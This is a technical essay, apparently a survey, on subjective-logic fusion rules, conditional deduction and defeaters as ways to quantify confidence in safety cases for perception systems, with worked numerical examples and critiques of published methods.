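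The formula cannot prevent this, because an opinion does not record which tests it came from. If another team had run 18 new tests and all had passed, its opinion would also be (0.9, 0, 0.1), and 0.947 would be the correct result. Somebody therefore has to keep track of the tests separately. Jøsang requires the opinions to be independent and no one's opinion to be counted more than once.

The Beta calculation requires only that test results be independent once we know the detector's true success rate, meaning that the result of one test then doesn't change the probability of passing another. If we don't know that rate, the results of two tests are related, because a good detector tends to pass both. In his 2013 draft, Jøsang uses time as a guide to independence. If two sensors observe a process during separate periods, their observations are independent and we can add them, but if they observe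 it during the same period, the observations are dependent and we should average them.

Separate periods are not enough for a machine-learned detector, however. There are several ways in which results that look separate can depend on each other:

- Two teams score the detector on the same images. They have one set of observations between them, even if they use different software.
- Two teams use different images from one dataset, and the people who labeled it overlooked cones in deep shadow. Both teams will then miss the same kind of failure.
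- A detector cannot recognize wet cones, and a camera films one wet cone for 30 frames. The 30 misses tell us little more than the first one did.

If two teams test the same detector on separately chosen random samples of the same roads, their results are independent evidence about that detector's success rate on those roads. But the results are not independent evidence for the broader claim that detectors trained this way are safe, because a single trained model is only one example of such a detector, no matter how many images the teams show it.

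The effect on confidence can be large. The detector described earlier found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Suppose each picture contained ten cones, and the results within a picture had a correlation of 0.3 (both figures are invented). Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 2,440 cones then provide about as much evidence as 660 independent ones. The estimated detection rate hardly changes, but the probability that the true rate is at least 95% falls from about 0.93 to about 0.75.

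### When two sources flatly disagree

Now suppose that one source is almost sure the claim is true, and another is just as sure that it is false:

(0.9, 0, 0.1) ⊕ (0, 0.9, 0.1) = (0.474, 0.474, 0.053)

Uncertainty has again almost halved, although the sources contradict each other. Many people would expect to be less sure after hearing two such reports, which raises the question of whether the rule is faulty.

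The arithmetic is correct. Eighteen successes and 18 failures make 36 observations, which is more evidence than 18 observations. The disagreement counts as dissonance, not vacuity (u), so a reader who looks only at u will miss it.

But the addition assumes that both sources observed the same success rate, and these results make that very hard to believe. If all 36 tests had the same chance of success, and half of them succeeded, the chance that all the successes would fall in one team's batch and all the failures in the other's is about 1 in 4.5 billion. Something almost certainly differed between the batches. If, for example, one team tested by day and the other by night, the engineers should split the claim in two, because "works half the time" is not true of either condition. The fused result is misleading because the two batches should not have been fused. An ordinary Bayesian who added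 the same counts would make the same mistake, and a simple check for conflict beforehand would catch it in both cases.

For a claim about a one-off event, such as whether Oswald shot Kennedy, Jøsang fuses the conflicting testimonies and then applies uncertainty maximisation. With a base rate of 0.5, the result above becomes (0, 0, 1), which means complete ignorance.

Van der Heijden and colleagues add that uncertainty should be maximised only after all the sources have been fused. Suppose a third witness arrives with (0.9, 0, 0.1). If we have already replaced the first two opinions with complete ignorance, the result depends only on the third witness, and the projected probability is 0.95. If we fuse all three opinions before maximising uncertainty, the witnesses have equal influence, and we get (0.321, 0, 0.679), with a projected probability of 0.66.

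Another approach, from Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller's *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (2015), is to lower the trust in each source according to the degree of conflict before fusing. For instance, discounting both of the opposed opinions by half gives (0.45, 0, 0.55) and (0, 0.45, 0.55), and fusing these gives (0.310, 0.310, 0.379). The uncertainty is almost four times that of the original opinions. This matches the intuition that at least one source must be wrong, but someone has to choose how much trust to withdraw.

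### The other fusion rules

By 2018 cumulative fusion was one of a family of rules. Averaging fusion takes the average of the counts instead of the sum. Weighted fusion also averages them, but gives each source a weight of 1 − u. Constraint fusion is Dempster's rule with base rates added. Consensus-and-compromise fusion keeps the belief that all sources share, and turns much of the conflicting belief into uncertainty. The table applies the rules to the two problem cases:

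| Rule | (0.9, 0, 0.1) with itself | (0.9, 0, 0.1) with (0, 0.9, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative | (0.947, 0, 0.053) | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) |
| Averaging | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) |
| Weighted | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) |
| Constraint | (0.99, 0, 0.01) | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) |
| Consensus and compromise | Division by zero | (0.09, 0.09, 0.82) |

Only consensus-and-compromise fusion increases uncertainty in response to the contradiction. The division by zero occurs because the multi-source definition by van der Heijden and colleagues scales up the compromise belief to fill the remaining mass, and there is no compromise belief to scale when the sources agree completely. Assigning the remaining mass to uncertainty would fix this and return (0.9, 0, 0.1).

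The differences matter in less extreme cases too. When Van der Heijden and colleagues fused three moderately different opinions under each rule, the projected probability ranged from 0.67 with averaging to 0.78 with constraint fusion, and the uncertainty ranged from 0.33 down to 0.08.

How should an engineer choose? Jøsang argues that no rule is right for every situation, and that a few examples cannot show whether a rule fits. A steel chain is as strong as its weakest link, while a relay swimming team is about as fast as its average swimmer. If all the swimmers are similar, the weakest-link model will predict the team's speed quite well, but it is still the wrong model. He proposes a series of questions:

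1. Should it be possible to combine totally conflicting opinions? If not, use constraint fusion.
2. Should two equal opinions produce the same opinion again? If not, use cumulative fusion.
3. Should a vacuous opinion affect the result? If so, use averaging fusion.
4. Should conflicting beliefs simply be averaged? If so, use weighted fusion. If they should become a compromise, add a step called vagueness maximisation.

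His example for constraint fusion applies the numbers from Zadeh's example to choosing a film. Zadeh's original was about two doctors who disagree over a diagnosis, and Jøsang's 2001 paper retells it as a murder case. In the film version, Alice strongly prefers one film, Bob strongly prefers another, and each gives 0.01 to a third. The rule selects the third film with certainty. This is sensible because it is the only film both are willing to see, but the same result would be absurd as a verdict on a murder suspect.

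For cumulative fusion, he suggests separate fingerprint, voice and face sensors that identify the same person. For averaging, he suggests a jury, since adding jurors does not add to the evidence presented in court. Weighted fusion suits a group of doctors in which those with no view of a diagnosis defer to the others. When an opinion based on 18 successes is fused with a vacuous one, averaging cuts the evidence to nine successes and gives (0.818, 0, 0.182), while weighted fusion leaves the original (0.9, 0, 0.1) unchanged.

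Jøsang prefers vagueness maximisation to consensus-and-compromise fusion because it is simpler with many sources. Vagueness maximisation moves conflicting belief to a set such as "one of these two diseases". For a yes-or-no claim, this step changes nothing, because "either yes or no" is the same as uncertainty. His recommended replacement therefore loses, for most safety claims, the one feature that made consensus-and-compromise fusion different.

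His questions are also mainly about what kind of answer the analyst wants. In a safety case, it would be better to start with where the evidence came from. An engineer who wants repeated agreement to increase confidence will answer "no" to the second question and arrive at cumulative fusion, whether or not the evidence is independent.

Averaging is not a safe default either. Averaging the 18 track tests and the 10 road tests gives 14 successes and the opinion (0.875, 0, 0.125). This is more uncertain than the track team's opinion alone, even though the road tests supported that opinion.

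Much real evidence lies between these cases. Suppose two teams each test the detector on 60 scenes, and 20 of the scenes are the same. Cumulative fusion counts 120 scenes and averaging counts 60, but there are 100. Jøsang's 2013 draft mentions a hybrid operator for such partial dependence, but his 2018 questions do not lead to one. If the teams kept a list of their scenes, they can count the 100 directly and do not need an operator. Two experts who have read some of the same reports have no such list, so somebody has to estimate how much of their evidence overlaps.

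## 2015 to 2026: carrying opinions through a whole safety argument

Fusion combines several opinions about one claim. A safety case contains many claims, and the top claim usually has no test results of its own, so engineers also need rules for passing opinions up to it from the evidence. Those rules have to account for weak reasoning as well as weak evidence.

### Duan's airport scanner

Cyra and Górski had used Jøsang's triangle in assurance arguments by 2008, but only to collect assessors' ratings, which they then converted to Dempster-Shafer values. Lian Duan and colleagues instead used opinions throughout the argument, up to the top claim. In *Representing Confidence in Assurance Case Evidence* (2015), Duan and Heimdahl start from the questions a reviewer might ask about evidence, such as whether the test harness works, whether the tested version matches the product, and whether anyone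 committed fraud.

Their example is an airport X-ray scanner. The top claim is that all causes of overradiation have been eliminated. In one branch, the claim is that the software works as intended, and the opinions are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for formal verification and (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) for testing. In the other, the claim is that a timer interlock works, and the opinions are (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) for a fault tree analysis and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for testing.

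Duan and colleagues fused the two opinions in each branch, then combined the branches with an early version of Jøsang's logical OR. The combined opinion's belief is b₁ + b₂ − b₁·b₂, its disbelief is d₁·d₂, and the remainder is uncertainty. The resulting opinion is (0.70, 0.22, 0.08) for the software branch, (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) for the interlock, and (0.94, 0.03, 0.02) for the top claim.

Much of that 0.94 comes from the OR. "All causes have been eliminated" sounds as if it needs both branches to hold. In *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016) explain that the scanner only overradiates if the software and the interlock both fail, and they change the top claim to "no overradiation". The OR is reasonable with that wording, provided the two safeguards don't fail for a shared reason.

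The 2016 method replaces the experts' opinions with a count of doubts. Reviewers list everything that might be wrong with the evidence and record how many doubts they have eliminated. If they have eliminated 16 of 30, Duan and colleagues represent the resulting confidence as Beta(16, 14), which has a mean of 0.53. In their example, reviewers have eliminated 11 of the 13 doubts about the software but only 5 of the 17 about the interlock. When Duan and colleagues treat the two as redundant safeguards, they use only the stronger branch, so the top claim gets Beta(11, 2), with a mean of 0.85.

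Counting doubts has two problems, though: a reviewer can split one doubt into two, and some doubts matter far more than others. Duan and colleagues address the second problem with weights between 0.5 and 2, which turn 16 out of 30 into 43.5 out of 61. This raises the mean to 0.71, but it also doubles the apparent amount of evidence, so the distribution narrows without any new evidence. If the reviewers eliminate every doubt, the distribution collapses to a spike at 1, which represents certainty, even if they considered only one doubt.

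*Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from fortiss, describes an implementation of the method in the modeling tool AutoFOCUS, which labels each goal in a GSN diagram with the number of doubts ruled out.

### NASA's counterexamples

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, soon asked whether anyone should trust such numbers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined twelve proposals from fifteen papers, including Duan's 2015 method. Five of the proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. A journal version followed in 2017.

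For each proposal, they tried to reproduce the published example and then changed it slightly to see if the answer became absurd. They kept the original operators and, where possible, the original weights, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for making variants.

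Reproducing Duan's example required working out which version of Jøsang's equations it used. The current equations did not give the published Beta distributions. Duan and colleagues had used an older version because they had come across it first. The older version maps the opinion (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to Beta(8, 3). The current one, with W = 2, maps it to Beta(15, 5), which represents twice as many observations.

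Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the scanner's software had passed a very thorough formal proof but failed a test:

| Claim | Original | Proof succeeds, test fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software works | (0.70, 0.22, 0.08) | (0.49, 0.49, 0.03) |
| The interlock works | (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) | (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) |
| Top claim | (0.94, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) |

A failed test of a scanner's safety-critical software lowers belief in the top claim from 0.94 to 0.90. Adding a weak code inspection with the opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4) raises it to 0.91. But the failure might come from something that neither a proof nor an inspection would reveal, such as a wrong compiler setting, and engineers should find the cause before anyone uses the scanner. Graydon and Holloway worry that engineers would use the 0.90 as an excuse not to look for it.

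The counterexample depends partly on fusion, which balances the proof against the contradictory test, and partly on the OR, which lets the interlock make up for the software because one safeguard is enough. Even if the software had certainly failed, belief in the top claim would still be 0.81. With an AND in place of the OR, the failed test would leave a belief of about 0.41 and a disbelief of 0.56.

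Other methods had the same weakness. Under Ayoub and colleagues' method, an argument about 21 hazards scored 0.801. When the proof for one hazard was worthless, the score fell only to 0.765. When Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the hazards as one large hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. Cyra and Górski's method erred towards too little confidence. An assessor with high confidence or better about each of twenty hazards ended up with very low confidence in the system.

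Only two of the proposals came with any empirical support. Cyra and Górski had 31 students judge small arguments. When students repeated a judgment, their answers differed by roughly 0.6 to 1.0 of a category on the rating scale, and the method's answers differed from the students' by about as much. This result is encouraging but limited, because the same data had been used to tune the method. For the other proposal, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed in a survey that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

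Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown such confidence figures to be a sound basis for releasing a critical system. They suggested checking whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with low figures have more accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby later replied to defend their own method, Assurance 2.0. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have resolved all serious doubts and judged the argument logically sound. A failed test would stop the assessment, so averaging could never hide it. They also call the regrouped hazards contrived. If you divide one test campaign into ten, each part provides less evidence, so confidence in each part should be lower and the total should hardly change.

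The first reply is good, and any method could adopt the same precaution. The second depends on assessors remembering to adjust their figures whenever someone redraws the argument. Neither reply provides the missing evidence that the numbers are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby think Duan's approach is ill-suited to their purpose. They want to measure the strength of an argument they have already found sound, whereas opinions mix strength with whether the argument is sound at all.

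### Yuan's templates

In a January talk, Rushby (2017) asked about all these proposals, "Don't you need a semantics first?" He answered, "Yes, but...". The question matters because GSN leaves experts to judge whether a goal needs all of its sub-goals or only one.

Yuan, Wu, Liu and Yang took a step towards such a semantics in 2017 by proposing four templates, each with its own operators. The templates cover a claim with one premise, a claim that needs all its premises, a claim for which any one premise is enough, and a claim with several alternative lines of support. They use conditional deduction, an operator that accounts for how well a premise supports its conclusion.

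As Herd and colleagues describe it, Yuan's template for "any suffices" applies deduction to each premise and then combines the results, which assumes that dividing the claim into sub-claims adds no uncertainty. Herd and colleagues instead combine the premises first and then apply deduction once. With two premises of (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13), and links that keep 95% of the belief, Yuan's order gives a belief of 0.87 and theirs gives 0.85. Yuan's order fits when the two links could fail separately, and Herd's fits when a single mistake in the reasoning would undermine both.

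### A traffic sign experiment

Until then, most of the numbers in this literature were invented. Herd and Burton trained an 18-layer neural network (a ResNet) on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and asked how far a safety case could rely on its measured performance. They focused on construction signs, because a highway autopilot that misses one may fail to hand control back to the driver.

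The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. With W = 2, this converts to the opinion (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). They gave a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% and recommended the lower figure as a cautious estimate.

Next they considered calibration, or how well the network's stated probabilities match actual outcomes. They turned the calibration error into an opinion with a belief of 0.995 and used it to discount the recall, which reduced the lower limit to 94%. Finally they discounted for gaps in the dataset. They had not measured its coverage, so they tried a range of values. With 99% coverage the lower limit was 91%, and with 90% coverage it was 70%.

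The limits are more cautious than labelled. For 470 successes and 10 failures, the range from 95.6% to 99.1% contains 99% of the Beta distribution. The 95% range is 96.2% to 98.9%, and using it would raise the lower limit after the calibration step from 94% to about 95%.

Discounting has a large effect because it adds uncertainty directly, and the original u was only 0.004, so an extra 0.005 more than doubles it. A belief of 0.995 in the calibration reduces 480 signs to the equivalent of about 218, and 90% coverage reduces them to about 17. It is hard to see why a 10% gap in the dataset should cancel nearly all the evidence from the signs that were tested. Discounting also double counts to some extent, because calibration errors affect recall when they cause missed signs, and the ten missed signs are already in the data.

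Herd and Burton conclude that single figures such as 98% tend to overestimate performance. Their experiment shows that the true recall could well be several points lower, but it could also be higher, and they did not test the network on a second, larger set of signs to find out. They acknowledge that someone still needs to check how well the discounted distributions reflect the actual uncertainty.

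### Safety contracts and conditional deduction

A 98% recall on clear pictures is also worth little if the camera is broken. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, therefore describe the top of a safety case as a contract: if certain assumptions hold, the system guarantees certain behavior. They need three opinions to evaluate it:

- whether the assumptions hold;
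- whether the guarantee holds if the assumptions do (sufficiency);
- whether the guarantee holds even if the assumptions fail (resilience).

The operator that combines them is conditional deduction. It corresponds to the law of total probability, which says that the probability of a conclusion C, given some uncertain premise P, is:

P(C) = P(P) × P(C given P) + P(not-P) × P(C given not-P)

For opinions, Jøsang's operator takes a weighted average in which the weights are the belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the premise:

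ω_C = b_P × ω_(C given P) + d_P × ω_(C given not-P) + u_P × ω_(C given ?)

Here ω stands for an opinion, and the formula applies to belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. The last term is the opinion we would hold about the conclusion if we knew nothing about the premise. To find it, we first average the two conditional opinions, weighting them by the premise's base rate. If one conditional has more belief and the other has more disbelief, we then convert as much of the average's belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty, while keeping the projected probability fixed and not letting belief or disbelief fall below the lower of its values in the two conditionals.

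In their example, the assumption is that the camera is working and within its operating range. They judge this "very likely true with high confidence", which they translate as (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). For sufficiency, they use 500 signs found and 10 missed, which gives (0.977, 0.020, 0.004). For resilience, they suppose that nobody knows yet whether the car can detect a faulty camera and switch the autopilot off, so the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

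The resilience opinion has no disbelief, so the conversion step does not apply. Half the uncertainty about the camera counts in its favor, so sufficiency gets a weight of 0.874 + 0.0375 = 0.9115 and resilience gets the remaining 0.0885. Belief in the top claim is then 0.9115 × 0.977 = 0.89, and the full opinion is (0.89, 0.018, 0.092).

Herd, Zacchi and Burton report a projected probability of 0.98 for this opinion, which is surprisingly as high as it would be if the camera were certain to work. With the 0.5 they list for resilience, the law of total probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.94.

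The difference comes from the base rate. Jøsang's 2016 book sets the conclusion's base rate to the probability the link gives when nothing is known about the premise. But an empty resilience opinion has no probability of its own and takes the conclusion's base rate, which is the number we are trying to find. The resilience opinion therefore drops out of the equation, and the sufficiency claim alone sets the base rate at 0.98. In effect, the calculation turns "we don't know what happens when the camera fails" into "it will probably work 98% of the time". The doubt shows up in the reported lower limit of 0.896, but an engineer who reads only the projected probability would miss it.

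### The 2026 semantics

Herd and colleagues extended conditional deduction from the top of the safety case to every link in it. They assign an opinion to each goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and two conditional opinions to each link, one for the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. Where several sub-goals support a goal, an operator first combines them into one premise, which a single link then connects to the goal.

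The engineer selects the operator according to the purpose of the step:

| Purpose of the step | Operator |
| --- | --- |
| All sub-goals must hold | Multiplication (AND) |
| Any one sub-goal suffices | Co-multiplication (OR) |
| Several sources support the same claim | Fusion: cumulative if independent, averaging if dependent, weighted if their confidence differs |

Multiplication of two independent opinions x and y works as follows:

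- b = b_x·b_y + [(1−a_x)·a_y·b_x·u_y + a_x·(1−a_y)·u_x·b_y]/(1 − a_x·a_y)
- d = d_x + d_y − d_x·d_y
- u = 1 − b − d
- a = a_x·a_y

The disbelief formula is the usual one for "at least one of the claims is false". When both base rates are 0.5, the belief formula becomes b_x·b_y + (b_x·u_y + u_x·b_y)/3. The terms in parentheses cover cases in which we believe one claim and are uncertain about the other. One third of their sum goes to belief because that share makes the projected probability of the combination equal to the product of the two projected probabilities.

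Co-multiplication reverses the roles that belief and disbelief play in multiplication. Belief is b_x + b_y − b_x·b_y, and with base rates of 0.5, disbelief is d_x·d_y + (d_x·u_y + u_x·d_y)/3. The resulting base rate is a_x + a_y − a_x·a_y.

The choice of operator can easily matter more than the evidence. For two sub-goals with opinions (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13), the combined belief is 0.49 if both must hold, 0.71 if they independently support one claim, and 0.90 if either is enough.

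### A worked example

Herd and colleagues demonstrate the method on an argument with seven goals. The top goal, G1, requires both G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that a hazard has been mitigated. It has two redundant lines of support, G4 and G5, but G5 has no evidence yet. G3 holds if either of two alternative safety measures, G6 or G7, works.

They give every link the same two conditional opinions. If the premise is true, the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05). If the premise is false, it is (0, 1, 0), or full disbelief. With Jøsang's rule for the base rate, a premise about which nothing is known then gives a conclusion about which nothing is known. So each link has a simple effect:

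- belief is multiplied by 0.95;
- disbelief stays the same;
- the lost belief becomes uncertainty.

The evidence is (0.9, 0, 0.1) for G4, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for G6 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for G7. Here is the whole calculation, with base rates of 0.5 going into each AND and OR:

| Step | Operation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence to G4 | Link | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| G4 with G5 | Fusion with an empty opinion | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
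| Fused support to G2 | Link | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| Evidence to G6 | Link | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| Evidence to G7 | Link | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| G6 or G7 | Co-multiplication | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Combined measures to G3 | Link | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| G2 and G3 | Multiplication | (0.775, 0.05, 0.175) |
| Combined sub-goals to G1 | Link | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Multiplying the beliefs gives 0.82 × 0.85 = 0.697. The mixed terms add (0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.85)/3 = 0.078, for a total of 0.775. Multiplying this by 0.95 for the last link gives 0.74.

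We rounded these figures at each step, as Herd and colleagues appear to have done. Without rounding, the top claim is (0.73, 0.05, 0.22), so the difference is harmless. The base rate matters more. If we carry it through every operation, the top claim has a base rate of about 0.33 and a projected probability of 0.81. If we reset the base rate to 0.5 at the top, the projected probability is 0.84. Readers can't tell which base rate applies if a report gives only belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

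An engineer can use the table to decide where to work next. If the team found evidence for G5 as good as the evidence for G4, belief in the top claim would rise from 0.73 to 0.77. Making all the existing evidence perfect would raise it only to 0.86, because the remaining doubt comes from the links and from the missing support for G5.

### Trying the NASA counterexamples on it

The 2026 semantics fixes two faults that Graydon and Holloway found in Duan's method. Duan's experts rated each piece of evidence by itself, although the same test report may support one claim well and another badly. In the 2026 semantics, each conditional opinion applies to a particular link between evidence and claim. Duan's example also put "all causes of overradiation identified" in a context box that had no effect on the calculation, whereas Herd and colleagues let assumptions affect the result.

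Suppose G4 rests on a strong proof, (0.95, 0, 0.05), and G5 on an equally strong test failure, (0, 0.95, 0.05). Belief in G2 falls to 0.30 and disbelief rises to 0.65. The top goal gets a belief of 0.27 and a disbelief of 0.67, so the failure is clearly visible there. This is partly because the top goal here needs both sub-goals, and partly because each link weakens belief but not disbelief. If the failed test concerned one of the two alternative measures under G3, the other measure could still hide the failure.

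Long lists of hazards remain a problem. If each of twenty hazards has the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) that it is under control, multiplying the opinions gives about (0.60, 0, 0.40), even though every item looks well supported. This is correct if the doubts are independent, since twenty separate 2.5% chances of being wrong add up. But if most of the doubt comes from a shared cause, such as whether the team's simulator is realistic, the probability that all twenty are under control could be as high as 0.975. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidence in a similar way but no longer recommend it for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low.

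The shape of the argument has a similar effect. G4 stands between the evidence and G2, and since G5 is empty, an author could leave both out and connect the evidence directly to G2. Belief in G2 would rise from 0.81 to 0.855 with no change in the evidence. Assessors can avoid this by giving trivial steps a conditional belief close to 1 instead of using 0.95 for every step.

Herd and colleagues did not run these tests or any of the empirical checks that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They support the method with a worked example that gives plausible results, which is also what most of the twelve earlier proposals offered.

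### Keeping or absorbing assumptions

The opinion (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) in the example is conditional on an assumption, A1. Herd and colleagues allow two ways to deal with it. An engineer can keep the assumption attached, so the result is "G1, given A1" and every claim further up the argument carries the same condition. The engineer can instead absorb the assumption by another conditional deduction, with A1 as the premise, to get an unconditional opinion. The assumption is then marked as used so that nobody discounts for it again higher up.

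Keeping the condition is more transparent, but the top claim of a large safety case could then depend on dozens of assumptions. Absorbing the assumptions gives one overall opinion, though someone has to estimate how likely the claim would be if each assumption were false.

If we treat a false assumption like a failed premise, as full disbelief in G1, an opinion of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) about A1 lowers belief in G1 from 0.74 to about 0.45. An unexamined assumption affects G1 differently from a false one. If nothing is known about A1, the opinion about G1 is roughly (0.04, 0.05, 0.91), and if A1 is certainly false, it is (0, 1, 0). In their sensitivity test, Herd and colleagues label a case "full uncertainty" but give it the numbers for total disbelief.

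### What the links cost

The small example has six supporting links and one assumption, so it needs fourteen conditional opinions to process three pieces of evidence. Each opinion has three numbers to choose, including the base rate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a real argument may have thousands of steps.

In a Bayesian network, a goal with ten yes-or-no sub-goals needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false, unless the analyst assumes some simpler pattern. Herd and colleagues combine the sub-goals first, so they need only two opinions for the step, however many sub-goals there are. But this treats every partial failure the same way, so under AND, one failed sub-goal out of ten has the same effect as all ten failing.

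It is less clear where these opinions should come from. Herd and colleagues suggest counting how often the conclusion did and did not hold when the premise was true, or asking experts if there are no counts. But few companies have a record of how often a claim like "the training data is representative" was true and the detector failed anyway. Herd and colleagues leave a proper procedure for future work and use the same values for every link in the meantime. An assessor in a hurry would be tempted to do the same, and the link opinions would then not reflect the particular argument.

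### When a premise fails

Herd and colleagues call the choice of (0, 1, 0) for a failed premise conservative, because it treats every premise as necessary for its conclusion. This makes sense for the step from G2 and G3 to the top goal, since a system is not safe if a serious hazard has not been mitigated.

Treating a conclusion as false because a premise is false makes much less sense when the premise is about evidence. Suppose a team learns that it tested the wrong version of a cone detector. The premise "this test report is valid for our detector" is false, but the detector may still be good. Concluding that it is bad would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The team has lost its reason to believe in the detector, so it should be uncertain whether the detector is good.

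For example, let the opinion about the report be (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the failed case is given full disbelief, the opinion about the detector is (0.665, 0.30, 0.035), and the detector may need repair. If the failed case is given an empty opinion, the result is (0.665, 0, 0.335), and the tests may need to be run again. Graydon and Holloway faced the same choice when they invented a proof with wrongly entered premises. They counted it as evidence against the claim, but said in a note that uncertainty might have been more appropriate.

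An engineer who chooses the empty opinion faces a more extreme form of the base rate problem from the safety contract. Neither conditional opinion contains any disbelief, so Jøsang's rule sets the conclusion's base rate to 1. All of the 0.335 uncertainty counts in the detector's favor, so its projected probability is 1, even though there is a 30% chance that the team tested the wrong software. To avoid this, the engineer has to set the base rate by hand. A base rate of 0.5 would give a projected probability of 0.83.

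## 2012 to 2025: from written doubts to the refuting challenger

The opinions on the links of a safety case describe how far a conclusion depends on its premises. They leave no obvious place for a specific objection, such as a reviewer's worry that nobody tested the cone detector on wet roads. In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.

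One purpose of recording defeaters is to counter confirmation bias. Diemert gives the example of the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. It had a safety case, but the accident inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

### Three kinds of defeater

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) sorted defeaters into three types, using the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen" as their example. The table also includes a version for the cone detector.

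| Type | What it attacks | Harry | Cone detector | If the defeater is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | Road recordings show it missing far too many cones | The claim is false |
| Undercutting | The inference | Harry's parents were both foreigners not settled in Bermuda | The test images show only dry roads | The claim may be true or false |
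| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was really born in London | The test report is for an older version | The claim may be true or false |

If Harry's parents were foreigners, his place of birth doesn't make him British, but he may have lived in the United Kingdom long enough to become a citizen. In the same way, a detector tested only on dry roads may still work well on wet ones.

The first two types come from the philosopher John Pollock, and undermining defeaters come from Henry Prakken. Pollock defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues use a stronger definition, in which the conclusion is necessarily false if the defeater holds. The difference matters when quantifying confidence, because a reason for denying a conclusion can be weak.

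### Gaining confidence by eliminating doubts

Goodenough and colleagues based their account of confidence on eliminative induction, which goes back to Francis Bacon and was developed by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. We list the reasons why a claim might be false, called doubts, and try to eliminate them one by one. If we have eliminated i of n doubts, the "Baconian probability" of the claim is i/n. We can't reduce 2/4 to 1/2, because 2/4 means that two of four doubts remain. 0/4 means that nobody has eliminated any doubts yet, not that the claim is false.

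They try this on a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail whenever it runs. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully, which eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. A proof that the inference is valid eliminates the only undercutting defeater. Three undermining defeaters remain open: the test's pass verdict may be wrong, the test may have used another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. In total, they eliminate four of the eight defeaters (4/8).

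They compare this with an ordinary probability. If one block in a thousand contains such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.996 before any test and 0.999 after the test. The test hardly changes this probability, but it raises the score for the rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4. They find the score more insightful because it shows why the test should make us more confident.

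But the score measures how much of a list the engineers have worked through, and the list depends on how they wrote the argument. The same program has two possible paths from start to finish, and the test covers one of them. If the engineers argue over paths instead of blocks, the score for the rebutting defeaters drops from 3/4 to 1/2, although the program and the test are the same. Goodenough and colleagues point this out and warn against comparing scores between arguments. They also count every defeater equally and leave weights for later work.

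Diemert reports a further objection from Graydon, one of the NASA researchers who tested the numerical methods. Graydon argues that Baconian probabilities only rank claims, so they don't measure how far apart two claims are, and adding them up through an argument is unjustified.

### Doubts that count fully or not at all

Goodenough and colleagues see only two options when engineers can't eliminate a doubt. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for example, the engineers can either fix it or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing.

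Other written methods are also all-or-nothing. Herd and Heinemann observe that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. Engineers have to refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before the safety case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that this is difficult in practice after deployment, when people discover new threats and vulnerabilities. The process would be more resilient if engineers could investigate new defeaters quickly and deal with the most significant ones first.

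Real projects also leave some doubts open for lack of time, money or knowledge. A manager then needs to know how much an open doubt matters, but most numerical methods could not measure this. According to Diemert, methods based on Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory leave defeaters out of their confidence calculations, and Assurance 2.0 appears to do the same.

Duan's count of eliminated doubts was an exception, but it treats each remaining doubt as a failure, whether the doubt proved justified or nobody has investigated it.

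Outside safety engineering, Oren, Norman and Preece (2007) had already used opinions for conflicting arguments in *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*. They did not model rebutting and undercutting attacks separately. By default, they combined the arguments for and against a conclusion with cumulative fusion, so an objection works like a few more negative observations. This suits an objection that consists of observations, but not one like "nobody tested it on wet roads", which includes no observed failures.

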